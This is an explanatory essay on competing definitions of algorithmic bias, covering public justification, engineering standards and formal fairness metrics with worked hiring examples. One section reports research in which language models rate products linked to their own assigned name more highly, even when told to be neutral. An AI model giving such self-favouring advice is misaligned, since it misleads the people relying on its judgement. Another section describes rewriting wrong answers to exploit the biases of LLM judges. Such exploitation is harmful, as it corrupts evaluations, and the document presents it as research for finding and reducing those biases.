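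The article then argues that calling an algorithm normatively biased implies that somebody must do something about it, such as correct it, compensate the people it disadvantaged or stop using it on everyone. The claim is therefore a moral demand as well as a description. People who exercise power over others, or try to, may make a moral demand only if it is *publicly justifiable*, meaning that nobody could reasonably disagree with it. A demand that everyone keep the Sabbath fails this test because it depends on a religious tradition that reasonable people reject.

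Disagreement is reasonable only if both people have equally good evidence and adequate moral motivation, and their disagreement is rational and would survive flawless reasoning on both sides. The article argues that standard childhood vaccinations can still be compulsory, since parents who refuse them impose a serious risk on a child who can't consent. When someone would agree after reasoning better or learning a missing fact, a demand only reminds them of what morality requires. But pressing the demand on someone who could reason perfectly and still disagree is authoritarian, because it treats them as someone to push around.

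This requirement covers laws, official guidelines, ethics committees and activism, including social media campaigns. It doesn't cover a philosophy seminar, most ordinary moral arguments, or a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release.

### The bank and the eye clinic

The article begins with a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority, B, than for the majority. The gap disappears once one controls for income, assets, education and credit history. But members of B do worse on these measures because they have faced discrimination at school, at work and in housing. Some people will say the algorithm is unbiased, because it estimates the chance of repayment accurately. Others will call it biased because it adds to an unjust gap in wealth, or because injustice has shaped the facts it relies on. Both groups may accept every fact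 about the bank and still disagree about what justice requires.

In one example, trained graders at an eye clinic examine patients for retinal damage caused by diabetes and decide who should see a specialist. The graders have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning they detect 90% of the patients who need a referral. A new algorithm has a sensitivity of 97% for an ethnic group called M and 100% for everyone else. In a variant of the example, its sensitivity for M is 89%. If 1,000 members of M and 1,000 other patients at the clinic need a referral, the results are as follows.

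| Who does the screening | Members of M found | Other patients found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained graders | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Algorithm, 97% for M | 970 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Algorithm, 89% for M | 890 | 1,000 | 110 |

The 97% algorithm gives referrals to 70 more members of M than before, but it also creates a gap where there was none. Whether this is wrong depends on the theory of justice. A strict egalitarian, for whom any inequality is wrong, would forbid it. A moderate egalitarian could permit it because so many patients benefit, but would still consider the gap a wrong that the developers have a duty to reduce. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, could regard the gap as justified. A sufficientarian cares about whether everyone has enough, and 97% is plausibly enough. A libertarian objects only to distributions that result from force, theft or deception,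 and the clinic has used none of these. Since the gap is not wrong under at least one reasonable theory, the article concludes that people in public settings should not call this algorithm biased.

At 89%, every theory gives a reason to object to using the algorithm on all patients, so a critic may call it biased. Members of M now get less than the sufficientarian's minimum, because 90% is the *standard of care*, the level that physicians expect of a colleague who isn't negligent. The libertarian can say that the clinic deceives members of M, since patients legitimately expect the standard of care. Even a utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, can object, because the clinic could use the graders for members of M and the algorithm for everyone else, which would find 1,900 patients instead of 1,890 and leave nobody worse off.

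A further version of the case adds a history of injustice. Members of M make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of referrals, largely because workplace discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure jobs and they can't afford time off for screening. The 97% algorithm lowers their share of referrals to 7.1%, but this is compatible with better care for them, because more of them are referred. For every 1,000 referrals under the old system, 73 were for members of M. With the algorithm, there are about 1,109 referrals, of which about 79 are for members of M. The article argues that one can reasonably deny that the clinic does anything wrong, since nobody expects a diagnostic tool to cure workplace discrimination. More generally, an action can add to an unjust inequality without being wrong. Taylor Swift's ticket sales, for instance, probably widen inequalities that racism and other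 prejudices helped to create, but it isn't wrong for her to sell tickets.

Under the resulting definition, an algorithm is biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group than for others, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of distributive justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves its users shirking their responsibilities.

### Complaints that the requirement would silence

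An obvious objection is that libertarians permit so much that hardly any complaint could pass. Suppose a lending algorithm rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with an identical risk profile, without force or deception. The article replies that a theory on which this is perfectly acceptable is unreasonable, because its defenders would have to show that such treatment involves neither harm nor disrespect, or that neither matters. Other libertarians think the treatment is wrong but oppose laws against it, favouring social pressure instead, which includes calling the algorithm biased. This reply works for direct discrimination, but it depends on excluding an inconvenient version of libertarianism as unreasonable.

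If the bank's algorithm predicts repayment equally well for both groups, it does not meet the definition's first condition, so it does not count as biased, and nobody needs to consult a theory of justice. The article itself says that an acceptable account must condemn the literacy tests that American officials used to stop Black citizens from voting. But a literacy test might measure literacy equally accurately in every group. The tests were wrong because officials made voting depend on literacy and used that rule to exclude Black voters. A definition that first requires unequal accuracy seems likely to miss such cases.

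The article places the burden of justification on the critic. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies public justification to AI systems themselves. He argues that these systems increasingly shape the basic structure of society, so egalitarian norms of justice apply to them and require them to meet a standard of public justification. On his approach, a bank that decides who can buy a house might have to justify its algorithm to members of B. That seems at least as natural as asking members of B to justify their complaint, because the bank has power over them and its critics usually have very little power over it.

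Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, doubts that public reason is the right tool. Responding to a proposal by Reuben Binns, she argues that addressing such bias ultimately requires an audit of the implicit moral assumptions of the societies that build and apply algorithms. If a whole society takes an unjust arrangement for granted, its members may agree on a standard that leaves the injustice in place. The *Bioethics* article partly answers this concern, because its standard is what people could accept after flawless reasoning, not what they accept now. But a committee has no flawless reasoners to consult, so its members will have to guess, and their guesses may reflect the assumptions that Benton wants to examine.

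Finally, the requirement may rule itself out, because requiring activists to stop making certain demands is also a moral demand. An egalitarian could accept all the facts, reason carefully and still hold that people may protest against injustice in terms that some of their opponents reasonably reject. If that position is reasonable, an institution could not, by the article's own standard, impose the requirement on her.

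The requirement would rule out some complaints that many people consider justified, mostly about accurate systems that widen unjust gaps. Avoiding the word "bias" wouldn't help, since "this gap is unjust and the bank must close it" is also a demand. But someone can accept that bias claims are moral demands without accepting so strict a rule about who may make them.

### Useful tendencies

If "bias" always means a fault, the word can't describe a good tendency. Ghosh and Wilson regard this as a serious defect in the definition, and criticise researchers who equate "bias" with "bad". They imagine a model that prioritises older adults over younger ones for flu shots, and children over adolescents. This could be called an age bias, but treating all ages alike would be unfair to the people most at risk. Ghosh and Wilson want to use "bias" for the tendency and "harm" for its bad effects.

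Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition leads to the same practical advice through different reasoning. The model systematically favours some ages, but not unfairly, so it isn't biased and nobody should change it. English has other words for what it does, including "tendency", "preference" and "priority", so losing "bias" as a neutral word matters less than Ghosh and Wilson suggest.

Defining bias as a fault causes trouble for people who measure systems before anyone has judged them. Suppose an auditor finds that an eye-screening algorithm detects 97% of cases in one group and 100% in another. If "bias" means a fault, she can't yet say whether she has found one, because that depends on the standard of care and perhaps on a theory of justice. She can report a three-percentage-point difference in sensitivity and leave the judgment to others, but she would have to avoid the word "bias", since using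 it would already judge the difference to be a fault.

Denying bias can also mislead. A bank that thinks its algorithm treats everyone fairly may announce that the algorithm is "not biased", and in the pejorative sense that may be true. But customers could easily take this to mean that members of B get loans as often as everyone else, which is false.

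## Bias as a tendency nobody intended or wanted

Engineering standards define "bias" neutrally and use an adjective, such as "desired" or "unwanted", to express a judgement about it. Under this definition, an auditor who finds that an eye-screening algorithm works slightly better for one group could call the difference a bias without yet condemning it. On this view, a tendency is undesirable when it departs from what the makers meant the system to do, or when somebody with a legitimate say in the matter doesn't want it.

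### Definitions from the standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write voluntary standards for AI. Their 2021 technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". "Treatment" includes perceiving, representing and predicting as well as deciding, so a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is biased under this definition. The definition compares cases with each other, whereas Danks and London compare a system with a standard. A university that rejects every applicant is therefore not biased by the ISO/IEC definition, although TR 24027 notes that qualified applicants would think it unfair.

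A bias is desired if the system needs it to meet its objectives, and unwanted if it is "not intended in the objectives". TR 24027 uses the word "fairness" for effects on society. It describes fairness but does not formally define it, because ideas of fairness vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. The glossary for ISO and IEC's other AI standards, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), covers bias and fairness together under trustworthiness. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues report in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (2024) that both documents describe fair treatment as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and is free of favouritism and unjust discrimination.

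The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues start from the statistical sense of bias and also quote a broader ISO definition, "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". They find the statistical perspective too narrow for the risks of AI, so they add the biases of institutions and of human thinking. They also distinguish biases that developers introduce on purpose from those that enter inadvertently or emerge in use. They call some of the purposeful ones beneficial, such as those that help a shopping site show people things they like.

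Newer documents keep the idea of unwanted bias. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends identifying and managing unwanted biases instead of trying to eliminate all bias. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) builds on TR 24027 and sets out steps for the whole life of a system, from identifying stakeholders to disposal. In November 2026 DIN, the German standards institute, published *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a draft European standard for use with the European Union's AI Act. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Roughly, the provider develops the system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

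### A fault that engineers can test for

The best argument for the engineering view is that people can use it to decide which biases to look for and which to leave alone. *The Bias Against Bias*, an article from the engineers' association IEEE about one of its working groups, gives the example of a retailer whose program decides who gets a store credit card. The program is biased against people who are unlikely to repay, and most people accept this.

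Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the group, suggests finding the biases that need attention by checking whether differences in a system's decisions come from differences in the input that are relevant to its task. A difference that nobody can trace to something relevant is probably an unwanted bias.

Suppose the retailer's specification lists income, debts and payment history as relevant. A tester takes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one gives the applicant's sex as male and the other as female. If the program approves 640 of the male copies and 590 of the female ones, then the outcome of at least 50 applications depended on sex, which the specification doesn't list. If the tester instead adds missed payments and approvals fall, the program is working as specified. She can run both tests without a theory of justice, and the retailer can learn from them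 what to repair.

Under this definition, useful tendencies don't count as undesirable bias, so they need no special exception. Clare James, another member of the IEEE group, observes that an app for managing women's health should be biased towards women. TR 24027 notes that profiling people by age may be unacceptable in hiring, while age can be critical in evaluating a medical treatment. Unlike a general rule against biases involving age, a specification can record that difference.

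### The bias and the test score

A program that passes the retailer's test might still favour men by some other route, such as the names on the applications. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) explain why no single test settles whether a system is biased, using a distinction from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly. Intelligence is a *construct*, and an IQ test is an *operationalisation* of it, an imperfect but measurable stand-in. They treat a model's bias as a construct too, and each bias test as one operationalisation of it.

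Van der Wal and colleagues don't offer a one-line definition of undesirable bias. They think bias researchers can make progress without agreeing on one, as psychologists have with intelligence, if they share a rough idea of it and state their assumptions. In their view, people can decide whether a difference in behaviour is unwanted only where the system interacts with society. A program that detects heart disease, for example, may have to take a patient's sex and ethnicity into account.

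Because a bias score is a stand-in for the bias itself, a model with twice the score of another need not be twice as biased. Many tests that supposedly measure the same bias do not correlate with each other. Small language models may also get low bias scores because they can't follow the questions and so answer more or less at random. An engineer who writes "must score below 0.1 on test T" into a specification may therefore get a system that meets it and still has the bias.

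Van der Wal and colleagues want researchers to measure biases inside a model before anyone builds a product with it. One language model may end up in translation software, a CV screener and a search engine, and knowing its biases helps people anticipate problems in all three. But at that stage a bias is neither wanted nor unwanted, because nobody has decided what the model is for.

### Separating "unintended" from "unwanted"

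People often use "unintended" and "unwanted" interchangeably, but a tendency can be either one without the other.

| | Generally acceptable | Unwanted by people it affects |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A retailer's program refuses credit to people who are unlikely to repay | A program schedules work for maximum output, at the expense of workers' health |
| **Unintended** | A self-driving car's vision system mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, but avoids both equally | Amazon's recruiting tool favoured men |

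Amazon's tool is the best-known case of a tendency that was unintended and unwanted. Barr and colleagues attribute its preference for male candidates to the shortage of female applicants in its training data. The other three cases are illustrations. The first two come from IEEE, and the mailbox example comes from ISO/IEC's TR 24027.

The mailbox error, like the Toronto schools' alphabetical queue, could become harmful in a new task. If a city used the same software to map hydrants for its fire brigade, people would want the error fixed, even though the original developers' intentions had not changed.

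The work scheduler does what its developers designed it to do. They chose output as the target and left health out, so it would pass a test against its specification. A chatbot whose developer had deliberately given it a political slant would also pass.

Whether a tendency is intended can also depend on how one describes it. A company that trains a screening system on its own past hiring decisions may intend the system to favour people like its past recruits without intending it to favour men, even if most of those recruits were men. A specification can help settle what was intended, but only if it states which similarities to past recruits matter.

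### Models that favour their own names

Unintended tendencies need not concern social groups. For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries, and found that language models strongly favour whatever is associated with their own name. In their main test, a word-association task, a model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a mixed list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and writes one of the names next to each word. A score of 1 means it paired its own name with every pleasant word and the rival's with every unpleasant one, and 0.5 means no preference.

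On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98. But when Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, it scored only 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini. They suspected that the website's hidden instructions included the model's name and that the programmers' interface did not, so they added a line to the instructions identifying the model. When the line correctly identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, its score against Gemini rose to 0.94. When the line identified it as Gemini, the score fell to 0.002, meaning that it gave nearly all the pleasant words to Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar but less complete pattern, with no clear preference between the two when the line identified it as ChatGPT.

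Word associations don't always predict decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but didn't systematically favour men when selecting people for them. They therefore asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice in three invented situations:

- An executive is considering a marketing manager who praises one language model and is dismissive of another.
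- A software firm is evaluating a security product that runs on one of the models.
- A hospital is considering a medical chatbot that runs on one of them.

In 20 of 24 comparisons, the candidate or product linked to the model's assigned name got significantly higher ratings. For example, when the instructions identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it rated the safety of the GPT-powered medical chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 and the Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When the instructions identified it as Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. Many of the gaps were under a quarter of a point, but the models' ratings vary so little that even a small gap matters. Lehr and colleagues calculated that the responses favoured the option linked to the assigned name 65.6% of the time. When they repeated half the tests with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%.

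This clearly fails Koene's test. A real difference in safety might justify a higher rating for one chatbot, but it couldn't explain why the ratings reversed when only the model's assigned name changed. The preference also appeared when the assigned name was "Kingo", a model Lehr and colleagues made up. No company would gain from promoting Kingo, so the companies probably didn't build in the preference to promote their products.

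Lehr and colleagues reject the idea that the models were just playing their assigned role, partly because telling them to be neutral made so little difference. That evidence seems weaker than they suggest, since the instruction left the assigned name in place. Their better evidence is that both models still paired words like "me" and "myself" with pleasant words in a version of the task with no assigned name. A hospital could object to the ratings without settling whether the models were playing a role.

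### Biases in automated judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Such judges have well-known weaknesses, such as preferring longer answers. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built a program that searches for unknown ones. It starts with a list of seven known biases and works in rounds:

1. A second, stronger model, the "teacher", rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to a known bias, for instance by making them longer, while trying to keep them wrong.
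2. The judge chooses between each rewritten answer and a correct one, and explains its choice.
3. The program collects the judge's mistakes and asks it to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more errors.
4. The teacher reads the explanations and proposes new biases that could account for the mistakes.
5. For each proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate set of questions, JudgeBench, to appeal to it. If the judge makes more mistakes than on the original answers, the bias joins the list.

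Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on each of seven fairly small models and confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per model. These included a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information and a preference for answers that match the source text exactly, even when a different answer is as good or better. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in mathematics. The error rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

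Those averages probably overstate the effect. Lai and colleagues listed only biases that raised the error rate on JudgeBench, then measured the average rise on the same benchmark, so the average could only be positive. Any increase was enough, however small, and some may have been due to chance. The smallest model had the most confirmed biases, 48, but its original error rate of 48.6% was already close to that of guessing. As van der Wal and colleagues warn, it is hard to distinguish bias from incompetence in a model like that.

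Lai and colleagues also used their program to build a harder set of questions, JudgeBench-Pro, which they checked by hand and with powerful models. Four of the five strong models they tested on it did no better than guessing. They report that training models on examples built from the discovered biases reduced the models' bias as judges.

The engineering view works very well here. Everyone involved wants the judge to pick the correct answer, so a preference for novelty or length is a fault when it leads the judge to pick wrong ones. Lai and colleagues could find and reduce such faults without having to settle questions of justice.

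### Discrimination on purpose

A tendency can be undesirable even when someone intended it. Suppose a letting agency orders a program that marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, and the developer delivers it. If only unintended tendencies were undesirable, this one would be acceptable, which is absurd. The wording of TR 24027 comes close to implying that only unintended bias is unwanted, because it introduces unwanted bias as bias not intended in the objectives.

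One reply is that "unwanted" is a separate condition from "unintended", and an unwanted tendency is undesirable whatever anybody intended. IEEE's article treats a bias based on gender or race as serious "whether intentional or unintentional", and Schwartz and colleagues say that biases can cause harm regardless of intent. This reply seems right, but it gives intention a smaller role. Knowing whether a developer meant to produce a tendency helps people decide whether to correct the program or its objectives, but not whether the tendency is acceptable.

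A second reply is to write the law into the specification. Developers already have to consider external requirements when they start a project, and a ban on discrimination could be one of them. The letting agency's program would then violate its specification. But this makes the engineering view depend on the law. The program would still meet its specification in a country that allowed landlords to reject foreigners, and the law itself gives intent more weight in some discrimination claims than in others.

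### Unwanted by whom?

If a definition of bias relies mainly on the word "unwanted", somebody has to decide whose wishes count. ISO/IEC's TR 24027 describes a program that reviews CVs and favours years of continuous service, which disadvantages carers returning to work. The developer may never have thought about carers. The employer may like the preference for unbroken careers, and the recruiter who uses the program may see only a ranked list. The carers would object, but they may never find out why they didn't get an interview.

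The draft European standard names the provider and the deployer but doesn't exclude others. Starting with them is practical because they write the specification and can change the system. But if only their wishes counted, the preference for continuous service would be acceptable whenever the employer liked it, and so would the work scheduler that ignores health.

Counting everyone's wishes equally makes the definition too broad. Hardly anyone wants to be refused credit, so every lending program would have an unwanted bias. TR 24027 also gives a case in which two people with reasonable aims can't both have what they want. An admissions official wants a university's scholarships spread fairly across regions, while a professor wants one for a particular deserving student in a certain research area. It recommends being explicit about the priorities and assumptions behind the system, which lets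 the losing side see why it lost but doesn't show that the decision was right.

A defender of the engineering view could use Koene's test to sort the objections. The applicant with a long record of missed payments has a weak complaint, because the record is relevant to whether she will repay. The carer has a stronger one if a gap in employment reveals little about how well she would do the job. This seems to be the best reply, and it gives the person judged a real say. But it doesn't help the workers, who object to the choice of output as the goal. Their speed and hours are relevant to output, but that relevance can't show whether output is a good goal.

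People's actual wishes are an unreliable guide to which tendencies are undesirable. Women whom a recruiting tool passed over couldn't object to its preference for men until someone discovered it. Other people object for bad reasons, like a tenant who doesn't want the letting agency to accept foreigners. Counting only what people would want if they were well informed and fair-minded would deal with both cases, but deciding who is fair-minded requires the kind of moral judgement that the engineering view seemed to avoid.

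In Europe, much of this judgement has fallen to the standards bodies. Barr and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act leaves difficult moral questions to organisations whose expertise is mainly technical. These organisations arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the questions themselves, and if they seek consensus among companies, campaigners and others with conflicting interests, they may never reach it. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than suggesting a better one.

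## Bias as failure to meet a chosen fairness definition

Many computer scientists choose a formal condition, called a *fairness definition*, and test whether a system's outputs meet it, rather than asking whose wishes count. A system that fails the test is biased by that definition. One that passes is "aligned" with the definition only in the sense that its outputs meet the condition, so a system can be aligned with a fairness definition that its users dislike or its developers have never heard of.

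According to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), a system's stakeholders need to agree on the form of fairness it requires, and their choice will depend heavily on the law. Barr and colleagues also want people to choose a definition openly and to suit the context, since nobody has found one that works everywhere. Lindloff and Siegert object to the common assumption that an unbiased model must be fair. The chosen-definition view supports their objection, because a model can meet one fairness definition and not another, as with Danks and London's standards.

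### Six definitions for a hiring program

Suppose a recruitment site uses a program to recommend applicants for interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified for the job. In both groups the program recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 48 of 60 (0.80) | 24 of 30 (0.80) |
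| Unqualified applicants recommended | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 7 of 70 (0.10) |
| All applicants recommended (selection rate) | 52 of 100 (0.52) | 31 of 100 (0.31) |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified (precision) | 48 of 52 (0.92) | 24 of 31 (0.77) |

Let G stand for an applicant's group. Let Q = 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and let R = 1 if the program recommends the applicant. P(R = 1 | G = A) is then the probability of a recommendation for someone in group A. Four well-known definitions compare probabilities of this kind:

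- *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(R = 1 | G = A) = P(R = 1 | G = B).
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal chances for qualified applicants: P(R = 1 | Q = 1, G = A) = P(R = 1 | Q = 1, G = B).
- *Equalised odds* requires equal opportunity and also equal chances for unqualified applicants: P(R = 1 | Q = 0, G = A) = P(R = 1 | Q = 0, G = B).
- *Predictive parity* requires equal precision: P(Q = 1 | R = 1, G = A) = P(Q = 1 | R = 1, G = B).

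The program meets equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both definitions. The program is still biased under demographic parity, because group B's selection rate is only 0.60 times group A's (American regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign). It is also biased under predictive parity, because a recommendation is right 92% of the time in one group and 77% in the other.

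The remaining definitions concern individual applicants, so nobody can check them from group totals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define *individual fairness* as treating similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how different applicants x and y are for the purposes of the job. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for x, and let D measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Every pair of applicants must then satisfy

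D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

When the only outcomes are "recommended" and "not recommended", D can be the difference between the two applicants' chances of a recommendation. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on the measure d and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A fixed pass mark usually breaks this condition, since two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it. Dwork and colleagues therefore use programs that make decisions partly at random. They expect that a regulator would typically impose d, or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

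Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in an imagined world where he or she belongs to another group. Let X be the other facts that the program has about an applicant, and let R[G←A] be the recommendation she would have received if her group had been A. For an applicant in group B, *counterfactual fairness* requires

P(R[G←A] = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(R[G←B] = 1 | X = x, G = B)

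and the same must hold with the groups exchanged. Working out either side takes a causal model, a set of assumptions about which facts influence which others. Suppose that women in some country have more gaps in their employment because their families expect them to care for relatives. A tester who wants to know what would have happened to a particular woman had she been a man first infers from her CV the background factors that her sex didn't influence, such as how hard she works. The tester then sets her sex to male and recalculates everything that depends on it, which may close the gap in her employment. Only then does the tester see what the program recommends.

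Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, think this definition corresponds almost directly to a paired audit, a test that changes only a signal of group membership, such as a name. The match seems looser, because changing the name on the woman's CV leaves the gap in place. A program that penalises gaps could therefore pass a paired audit and still violate counterfactual fairness.

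Leaving the protected attribute out of the data doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them and have more accidents. People of one race also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer leaves out race and sets prices by colour, it overcharges people of that race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race, because the model can then separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

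### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose the recruitment site chooses demographic parity and raises group B's recommendations to 52. Only 30 people in group B are qualified, so at least 22 of the 52 would be unqualified. If the site instead cut group A's recommendations to 31, at most 31 of its 60 qualified applicants (52%) would be recommended, compared with 80% in group B.

No useful program can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds here. Under equalised odds, a program recommends a share t of the qualified and a share f of the unqualified in both groups, so it picks 60t + 40f people from group A and 30t + 70f from group B. Demographic parity requires these numbers to be equal, which happens only when t = f. The program would then recommend qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

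Predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses in one equation. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, known as its *base rate*. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the program recommends, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it recommends. PPV, for positive predictive value, is another name for precision. In a group of n people, the program recommends n × p × TPR qualified people and n × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified ones. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those recommended is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives

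FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.6/0.4 × 4/48 × 0.8 = 0.10 in group A and 0.3/0.7 × 7/24 × 0.8 = 0.10 in group B, which matches the table. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. A program that recommends any qualified people can avoid this only by never recommending an unqualified one, which makes its PPV 1 and its false positive rate 0 in both groups.

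The next table keeps the 52 recommendations from group A fixed and varies those from group B.

| Recommended from group B | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 qualified, 7 unqualified | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 qualified, 22 unqualified | Yes | No | No | No |
| 24 qualified, 28 unqualified | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 24 qualified, 2 unqualified | No | Yes | No | Yes |

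Precision is equal in the last row, since 24 out of 26 is the same fraction as 48 out of 52. But the system achieves this by recommending only 3% of the unqualified people in group B, compared with 10% in group A, and it lowers group B's selection rate to half of group A's.

The same conflict was behind a public argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that both were right about the numbers. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base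 rates, if precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for programs that give probabilities instead of yes/no answers. They consider three conditions, which for a hiring program would be as follows:

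- *Calibration within groups*: of the applicants in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: unqualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.

A program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only when it is close to one of these two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside these two cases, someone will always have a natural ground for calling a set of scores biased.

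### Choosing a definition for hiring

Some of the conflicting conditions may not be requirements of fairness, so the theorems don't show that fair hiring is impossible. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, say that calling such a result an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". An employer still has to choose a definition, and each has something in its favour.

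Demographic parity is the easiest to check, because it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion about who is qualified. Chouldechova thinks it suits employment and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt and colleagues, following Dwork and colleagues, object that demographic parity permits careless or cynical choices. A site could pick 52 people from group B by lottery, of whom about 16 would be qualified, and still have equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues report that something similar apparently happens at certain firms, which interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. The poor results might then serve as an excuse for future discrimination. Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect program, since one that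 recommended all 90 qualified applicants and nobody else would select 60 from group A and 30 from group B.

A perfect program always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, which is one of the main reasons Hardt and colleagues prefer them. Equal opportunity also addresses perhaps the most natural complaint an applicant could make, that a person with her abilities would have had a better chance in the other group. Hardt and colleagues add that their definitions shift the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the employer. If the program is bad at recognising qualified people in group B, the employer has to accept worse results overall or collect better information. The extra condition in equalised odds protects unqualified applicants in group A from the situation in the third row of the table, where they have a 10% chance of an interview and unqualified applicants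 in group B have a 40% chance.

Predictive parity matters most to whoever reads the recommendations. If a recruiter notices that 92% of the recommended people from group A are qualified, but only 77% of those from group B, the recruiter has a reason to start discounting recommendations from group B. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same argument for calibration. If a score means different things in different groups, the people using it have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

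The two individual definitions avoid some of these problems but require more knowledge. Individual fairness rules out picking carefully in group A while using a lottery in group B, because equally able applicants would have different chances. But someone has to decide how similar any two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues call access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Counterfactual fairness can address injustice that happened before anyone applied, such as when a prejudiced former employer kept an applicant out of work. But it requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, and experts may disagree about that model.

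Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity all rely on knowing who is qualified, and an employer's records may be wrong about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who judges applicants' reliability by references from earlier employers. If those employers call women unreliable after a few absences but excuse the same absences in men, the references are skewed against women, and any program that learns from them will be too.

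In the hiring example, suppose that 20 of the 70 people in group B listed as unqualified are in fact qualified. Group B then has 50 qualified people instead of 30. The program recommends 24 of the 30 listed as qualified and, at its usual rate of 10%, two of the 20 wrongly listed as unqualified. It therefore recommends 26 of the 50 qualified people in group B, or 52%, compared with 80% in group A. An auditor who trusts the records will calculate 80% for both groups and report that the program meets equal opportunity.

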